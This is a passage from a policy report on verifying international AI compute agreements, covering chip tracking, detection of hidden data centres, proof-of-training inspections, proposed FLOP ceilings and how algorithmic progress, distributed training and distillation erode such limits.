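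If this growth continued at 2.6-fold a year and officials began tracking all new chips today, the chips that predate tracking would make up 38 percent of the world's capacity after one year and 15 percent after two. Even an imperfect search for old chips would then soon leave only a small share uncovered. But a million hidden chips could still train any model that they could have trained before. Every quarter without tracking also adds millions of chips that inspectors may later have to find. If the agreement capped production, the old chips would remain a large part of the total for much longer.

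Under a cap in H100-equivalents, a state could also run many more AI agents without exceeding its limit by replacing its old chips with new ones. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Inference for AI agents also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which have improved faster. Epoch's separate index of the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, in Epoch's model, one Nvidia GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200. In a test with a real AI model, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput, so the true gain may be smaller.

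### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is often the easiest sign of a data centre to see from above. The table shows how this sign becomes harder to spot as facilities get smaller. The counts of data centres come from a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
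|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A facility with a tenth of the capacity would have no cooling towers, and nothing on its roof would look unusual.

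Joshua Clymer tested this with a program that identifies data centres from satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but only of the same exteriors, and the suspected state can close its airspace to them.

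Electricity records are an independent clue because data centres draw power at a steady rate day and night. A utility company can see a 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power. A 100-kilowatt data centre resembles any of millions of mid-sized businesses. The method needs the utility's cooperation, and it fails if the facility generates its own power.

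Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure depends on a single open-source analysis, and they say they have not investigated concealment in much depth. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better by combining satellites with informants, intercepted messages and sales records. An agreement could also protect and reward whistleblowers, who would be more useful against large sites because more people work there.

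### How long would a hidden data centre need?

The size of a hidden facility determines how long its owner needs to train a forbidden model. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, a facility with 10,000 of them performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
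|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The assumed speed is realistic for a skilled team, but a hidden project might not achieve it. EngGPT2's developers reached only about a sixth of that speed per chip in their main training phase, which would make all the times in the table about six times longer.

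These times limit how slowly inspectors can work. If training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are forbidden, a hidden facility with 10,000 chips can finish one between two monthly visits. If inspectors find the facility after three weeks, their governments have about one week to act. Construction gives some extra warning, but only if someone notices the site before training begins. Chips can take weeks or months to come online after delivery, according to Epoch AI, and the building takes longer.

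A registered data centre poses a different danger, because its owner could expel the inspectors. Everyone would notice at once, but a site with 100,000 chips would then need only three days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 29 days to reach 10²⁶. Chips that stop working unless their certificate is regularly renewed would help, because the other parties could refuse to renew it.

The table also shows why violations become much harder to detect when they need less compute. A violator taking a year needs about 79,000 chips for 10²⁷ FLOP, 7,900 for 10²⁶, 790 for 10²⁵ and 79 for 10²⁴. The outright prohibitions in existing proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁷, satellites would normally find the facility needed for a year-long violation, though a determined state might be able to hide it. At 10²⁶, the facility is slightly below the size at which detection becomes unreliable, and at 10²⁴ it fits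 in a shipping container. Each tenfold fall in the compute needed lets the violator choose between a facility a tenth of the size, which is harder to find, and a training run that takes a tenth of the time, which is harder to stop.

A strict limit on chips alone can therefore make large secret projects difficult, but it can't guarantee that nobody is secretly training a modest-sized model. States can get closer to that guarantee only if they monitor nearly all existing chips before the compute needed to train such a model falls much further.

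### Would checks on 80 percent of the hardware be enough?

No regime will find every chip. Harack and colleagues consider a case where 80 percent of a state's hardware is checked perfectly and the rest is unmonitored. They argue that whether this is enough depends on what the agreement is for.

If the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model, the computing power left unmonitored matters much more than the percentage of chips monitored. If monitoring covers 80 percent of chips, a state with 50,000 H100-equivalents has 10,000 unmonitored, which would need 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A state with 2.8 million has 560,000 unmonitored, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 52 days. To leave no more than 10,000 unmonitored, inspectors would have to cover 99.6 percent of the larger state's chips.

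Monitoring 80 percent of computing capacity is much more useful if two rivals mainly want to know that neither is far ahead, because each then knows that the other's unmonitored capacity is at most a quarter of its monitored capacity. Either could still surprise the other, but this limits how large the surprise could be. Partial coverage may also be enough for rules about AI services that millions of people use, since companies need a lot of hardware to offer these services and can't easily keep them secret.

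If a state can choose what runs on the unmonitored fifth of the chips, however, it will keep its most sensitive work there. An agreement about military AI could then cover 80 percent of the hardware but almost none of the activity it was meant to restrain.

Harack and colleagues suggest a way to bring some military hardware into the regime. Both sides would inspect a set of chips, seal it in a shipping container and install monitoring equipment. The owner could then move the container to a secret location, from which it would send enough data to show that nobody had opened it or broken the rules. They acknowledge that the idea is highly speculative. For example, the other side might find the container by triggering a small tremor and noting exactly when the container's sensors registered it. The containers could still suit rivals who fear each other's development of new models more than their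 use of existing ones. These rivals could require all major development to take place in large data centres at known locations, and allow only inference in the containers.

All of these calculations assume that the parties know the total number of chips, which they currently don't for China. Epoch AI counted about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Part of the gap depends on whether rented chips count as China's, since they would be in the host country's registry. But if inspectors took 1.1 million as the total and China actually controlled 2.8 million, perfect checks on 80 percent of the declared chips would cover less than a third of the actual total.

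## How would an agreement on large training runs alone work?

An agreement on large training runs would restrict only one use of chips, and states could own as many as they like. It would set a compute threshold and impose a ban, a licence requirement or a duty to declare on every training run above it. Whichever rule the parties choose, they would need a way to find out how much compute each run used, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model.

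Inspectors need different information to enforce each of the three rules. For a ban, they need only the run's total compute. A licence usually comes with conditions, so inspectors may also have to examine the training data, the methods or the finished model's test results. A duty to declare requires the least information about each run, but inspectors must still be able to find undeclared runs.

### Four ceilings, a thousandfold apart

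Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare specify compute thresholds. One is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

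| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none specified | none specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ operations per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

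The proposals disagree less than their ceilings suggest, because all of them would restrict training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit all runs above 10²⁵.

The speed limits narrow the gap further. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the lower limit of 10¹⁹ corresponds to about 10,000 H100s and the higher limit of 10²⁰ to about 100,000. If these limits apply to the machines used for training, and each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about eight years under the lower limit and 290 days under the higher one. The lower limit would therefore constrain most developers long before the ceiling on total compute did.

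The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either, and they set their own ceiling low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained with less to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because they wanted a margin for better methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ to train now would take 10²⁴ in about six years.

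This caution puts the ceiling below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many have public weights that nobody can recall. But the draft treaty would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A company with as many chips as OpenAI used for Astra could pass even the highest ceiling within a year.

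### From the training plan to proof of training

A training plan contains everything that determines the outcome of a run: the data, algorithms, settings (hyperparameters), and starting weights or the source of randomness that generates them. Anyone with the plan and enough chips could produce nearly the same model, so developers guard it closely. Inspectors who see the plan in advance can work out how much compute it needs and check for forbidden data or methods, but they can't tell from the plan alone whether the developer will follow it.

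A training transcript is a record of the run itself. It contains the data and settings that the developer used, along with copies of the weights saved along the way. A proof of training is evidence that a particular transcript really produced a particular model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might get such evidence from a developer who is trying to cheat. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) His method has five steps:

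1. Each chip takes snapshots. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses it and copies these weights to the owner's storage. The firmware also records a short digital fingerprint of them. If the owner knew the timing, it could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
2. For every fingerprint, the owner commits to a transcript of the run that supposedly produced those weights.
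3. The owner and the inspectors jointly test whether the transcript is genuine, for instance by re-running parts of it and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones.
4. If it is genuine, they check whether the run broke any rules.
5. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips. They confirm the serial numbers, compare the stored fingerprints with those the owner reported, and look for signs of tampering.

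The method relies on weights being very hard to fake. Even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, a chip's piece of the model could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values. A cheater would therefore have to invent an innocent-looking transcript that leads to exactly the weights the chip recorded. Shavit thinks it plausible that this would be very difficult, but leaves the full solution as an open problem.

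Re-running a whole training run would cost as much as the original, and small hardware differences would probably keep the results from matching exactly. Inspectors would therefore re-run only a part, which is a good way to expose a largely invented transcript but can easily miss a small omission. Suppose that the saved weights divide a run into 1,000 segments and inspectors re-run 30 of them, chosen at random, for 3 percent of the original cost. They have a 96 percent chance of testing at least one false segment if a tenth of the segments are false, but only a 3 percent chance if just one is.

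A data centre could also show that it had no compute left over for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify the entries. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to account for 92 percent of that compute to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 99 percent to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would not need to verify any entries to rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the site could not supply that much compute in a year.

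### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, since one chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a forbidden run. For a year of regular inspections, Shavit's formula simplifies to

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here n is the number of inspections, p is the desired chance of catching the violation, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip would reveal it.

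Suppose a state with a million H100s secretly spends a year on a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it used every chip perfectly, it would need 317 of them. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of taking at least one in a month. So q is 317/1,000,000 × 0.95, or about 0.0003, and a 90 percent chance of catching the state requires about 7,600 inspections a year. Stretching the run over more months would barely help the state, because it could use fewer chips at a time but inspectors would have more chances to find one.

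The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the forbidden run. In 2023, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world if each examined 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a future world stock equal to about 30 million H100s, but by September 2026 the stock had probably reached 40 million. With that stock, the same calculation gives about 310 inspectors for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, three for a limit of 10²⁷, and about 3,100 for a limit of 10²⁴, the most cautious of the three.

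These figures are for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because snapshots from before a run passed the limit would not show a violation. Inspectors might also find the violation up to a month after the run ended. To catch a run in progress, they could look for runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit. Looking for runs at a quarter of the limit would take about four times as many inspections.

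The method would not cover all chips. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. He therefore expects owners to exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. Shavit also assumes that cheaters will break the rules only if they can still appear innocent, so his method is not designed to stop a state that openly leaves the agreement.

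### Blunt limits and fine-grained checks

An alternative is to restrict how chips are connected, without monitoring what they compute. Scher and Thiergart consider one version especially promising, in which chips would have fast links within a group of, say, 128, but very slow links to other groups.

This would hinder training much more than inference. Groups that train a model together must exchange updates to its weights. If the model has 100 billion weights and the update to each weight takes two bytes, each exchange transfers 200 gigabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, one exchange takes about 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges take about five years. The same link could carry more than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second, so the chips could still serve users.

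To check such a limit, inspectors would have to see the cables and monitor the connections, but they would not need to see the code, data or model. However, the limit would slow permitted training and any other work that needs many linked chips. Operators might also have to rebuild their data centres if the parties changed the threshold.

A blunt limit also makes a forbidden run slower and more expensive but does not rule it out. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without exchanging anything with other groups, so the MIRI ceiling would require smaller groups. If developers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps and the model still learned well, the five years of waiting would shrink to about four days. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in such distributed training could let many modest data centres carry out one large run together.

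Fine-grained checks could stop forbidden runs and let everything else proceed at full speed. For example, chips could stay locked until inspectors had licensed the training plan. Automated tests during the run could stop it if the model developed dangerous abilities. These tests would have to be quick, and running them on the developer's machines might reveal the questions to the developer. Tests after training could be more thorough, but they couldn't prevent a dangerous model from being created.

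The disadvantage of fine-grained checks is that the inspectors' systems need access to the plan, the transcript or the model itself. Partial re-running, for instance, needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The technology for detailed checks on a hostile state is not ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. They were more optimistic about adding a secure processor to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

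About a year later, the MIRI researchers still expected that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand secret cheating by a competent state. They knew of no significant progress since a 2024 report gave that estimate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) mentions more recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that this doesn't show that a whole regime could keep secrets from a hostile state.

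Until better tools exist, inspectors stationed at the data centres can often do the same job. This could work much sooner, but operators would have to accept foreign inspectors in their buildings or switch their chips off.

### A treaty on training that also has to monitor chips

The MIRI researchers want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which they think may take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would form an Executive Council and have to agree on every important decision, while a technical body would run the regime day to day. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of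 years before someone else caught up, so the researchers want the rules to apply worldwide.

A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance and provide all the code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. The body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the Council's approval.

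These rules restrict only training, but the draft treaty needs several more articles to enforce them. (It also restricts research into better training methods.) Within 120 days, states would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would also coordinate monitoring of new chips from the factory onwards. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

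The 16-chip limit was chosen to fit the training thresholds. According to the draft's calculation, which assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore secretly do a run that should have been reported, but a banned run would be impractically slow. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, unmonitored clusters could be ten times as large and still take two years to reach it.

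Inspectors would also have to monitor inference, because chips that are supposedly answering users' questions might be training a model. So a treaty that restricts one stage of the value chain would require monitoring at least three others, namely the production of chips, their location and their everyday use. Shavit's lighter system also depends on tracking chips. Without tracking, a developer could declare half its chips, pass every inspection and train a forbidden model on the other half.

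Under an agreement that restricts only large training runs, chip owners could still buy more chips and run existing models on them, which a strict cap on the number of chips would prevent. But they would have to accept far more intrusive monitoring than under a chip registry, where inspectors need to know only where the chips are. The MIRI researchers believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, although they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

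### Declaring runs without limiting them

States that reject a limit on the size of training runs might still agree to tell each other about large ones. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any run above a set amount of compute before it began and allow the other to monitor it. The agreement would allow runs of any size, as long as those above the threshold were declared and monitored.

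National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A jointly run secretariat would compare limited reports from these records with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could request access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

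In return, each side would get warning of what the other was building. A government that knows about its rival's large runs is less likely to be surprised, and it has less reason to assume the worst and start an emergency programme of its own. Daley thinks this is plausibly attractive only under three conditions:

- Both states expect AI development to continue.
- Neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.
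- The possible cost of emergency programmes is greater than the benefit of keeping runs secret.

He assumes these conditions hold and doesn't try to show that they do. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the country that is behind might welcome warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. Other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services would also have to cooperate, or either side could train its models there.

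Monitoring would have to work during training, because discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late. Daley therefore calls for continuous checks or checks during training, together with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. If each side also had to declare its runs a month in advance, the other would have about two months' warning before a month-long run produced a finished model.

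An agreement to declare large training runs would give states less reason to cheat than a ban would, because they could carry out any run they were willing to disclose. But the runs they most wanted to hide would probably be the ones their rival most needed to know about. Finding those runs would take the same chip inventories and inspections as enforcing a ban at the same threshold. Verification would be less demanding mainly in that inspectors would need to know only that a run was taking place and roughly how large it was, so developers could keep their data and methods private.

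## How fast do better methods weaken a limit on computing power?

A training ceiling limits the number of operations in a run, but the parties care about what the resulting model can do. A fixed ceiling permits more capable models over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. If methods improve threefold in a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year will produce a model about as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

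*The Closing Window* describes two problems that arise as better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. The training may fall under the ceiling, so that a developer can do it legally in a monitored data centre. It may also become possible on a cluster too small for the agreement to monitor. Lowering the ceiling would make the training in the monitored data centre illegal, but it wouldn't help anyone find the unmonitored cluster.

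### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the study found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the main phase of training, halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The 95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of between 1.8x and 6.3x a year.

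A study of the price of running models also found an improvement of about 3x a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading because the other figure is for training, whereas this one is for running finished models, where most of the gain comes from small models that learned from large ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. To separate better methods from more compute, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. On average, capability C rose with training compute F as

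C = 0.168 × ln F + b

where b is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three Llama families give 5x, 4x and 20x when taken separately, and with statistical error the range is from 1x, meaning no progress at all, to 50x.

By these figures, a freeze on training compute would roughly halve the speed of progress if methods kept improving at the same rate. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute fixed, they would still gain about 0.3 units a year, though this estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

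MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly others can match a capability that someone has already reached. For each of 13 score levels on a benchmark index, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 a year on a weighted average. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable, can often copy the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

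No line has more than eight models on it, and the yearly rates range from 2x to about 30,000x. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high figures. The author left them out and still got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stood, including that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Yet the critic also forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall 13-fold over the following year. The author's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

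Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10x a year across all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. Its author, who worked on some of the earlier studies, is uneasy about such figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year they would differ a millionfold in efficiency, which seems hard to explain given how similar their designs are.

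If methods improve by a factor g each year, a training run of fixed size becomes ten times as effective after ln 10 / ln g years. A thousandfold gain takes three times as long. By then, a run at the lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be as effective as a run with the original methods at the highest, 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Gain per year | What the estimate measures | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
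|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | The most capable models, central estimate | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10x | All training, best guess | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16x | Catching up, median | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60x | Catching up, weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The catch-up rates apply if only some states accept a limit, because the others would keep producing models to imitate. Under a worldwide limit, no developer would be far ahead, so catching up should slow once developers had learned what they could from existing models.

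### Do small runs gain as much?

These averages may exaggerate the danger from small secret runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other improvements raised the total, but it stayed below a factor of 100.

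Much of the remaining gain from better methods seems to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, in models with 1.6 to 29 million weights. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data adds a further 3.7-fold gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in the same time.

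Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress in small runs. They combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Efficiency rose by 1.57x a year, so a tenfold gain would take about five years. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model design raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han think some gains would appear only in larger runs, and they didn't test artificially generated data or anything after pretraining.

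However, these runs are far smaller than any that a treaty would restrict. At the training speed assumed earlier, a single H100 completes 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about a year. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be large enough to get the full benefit of the transformer. The evidence on scale is therefore much less reassuring about a state with a hidden data centre than about people with gaming computers.

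The same evidence is more encouraging for a treaty when applied to future progress. If methods seemed to improve quickly mainly because developers kept training larger models, a ceiling on compute would also slow the gains from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops growing once compute does. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers might overlook the best new methods, because these can look unimpressive in small tests.

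There are three reasons not to rely on this. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to modern runs requires an enormous extrapolation. Models have also become more capable in the past year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI attributes to better data. Finally, a ceiling on compute would change what researchers work on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, under a lasting shortage, developers might learn to make much better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

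DeepSeek trained a strong model despite a shortage of good chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But the improvements that mattered most to DeepSeek work best in large runs.

Developers also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods available to everyone improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61-fold. It finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small training runs gain little from better methods. A ceiling that is safe for an average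 developer might therefore be too high for the most efficient one, so treaty drafters would have to plan for that developer.

For training runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, it seems reasonable to plan for efficiency gains of 3x to 10x a year as long as research continues freely. The actual rate could be lower or higher, so a treaty that depended on knowing it precisely would be at risk of failing.

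### Many sites, longer thinking and stronger teachers

A state could also exploit the way an agreement counts compute. For example, it could split a training run across many sites, use more compute when the model answers, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Dividing a training run among several sites doesn't reduce its total compute, so a forbidden run remains forbidden, but each site may be small enough to escape monitoring. The MIRI draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and one such cluster can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. In that time, five clusters could together reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 50 could reach 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for 50 clusters would cost around $25 million.

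The sites would have to exchange updates over ordinary internet connections, which is slow but can work. In 2024 Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the draft's reporting threshold and about a seventeenth of its ceiling. This is an early result, and nothing suggests that larger runs of this kind are impossible.

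*The Closing Window* lists several responses. An agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they can train, or it could lower the number of chips they may contain. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run, although a competent state might be able to disguise them. If providers could not detect a run, intelligence agencies would have to.

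The second way to get around a training limit is to use more compute for inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to them was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On tasks that benefit from long reasoning, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to use, because it produced many more tokens for each answer.

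The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that rapid growth in this use of inference would derail governance based on training thresholds. A model below the threshold could do what only models above it used to do, if its owner paid for enough computation. Very capable models would also become expensive to use, so their owners could run fewer copies. Dangerous work that needs a great deal of inference may be possible only in large data centres, which an agreement could already be monitoring.

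However, some dangerous tasks are cheap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. Raising that price tenfold would do little to deter a criminal.

The third way around the limit is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for much larger models, a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could come close to a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DistilBERT is tiny by today's standards, so this only illustrates what might be possible.

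Distillation requires a teacher model, and a worldwide ceiling would stop developers from training stronger ones. One reader of the MIRI post therefore concluded that rapid catching up is less worrying for governance if it depends on distillation. The gains should run out once student models have learned what they can from existing teachers. But existing models with public weights would remain available as teachers, including many trained with more compute than the lowest proposed ceiling allows.

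An agreement could count the compute that a teacher model uses to generate training data as part of the student model's training run. This would stop developers from hiding a large part of a training run by calling it inference, but it still wouldn't count the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

### Should an agreement count compute at all?

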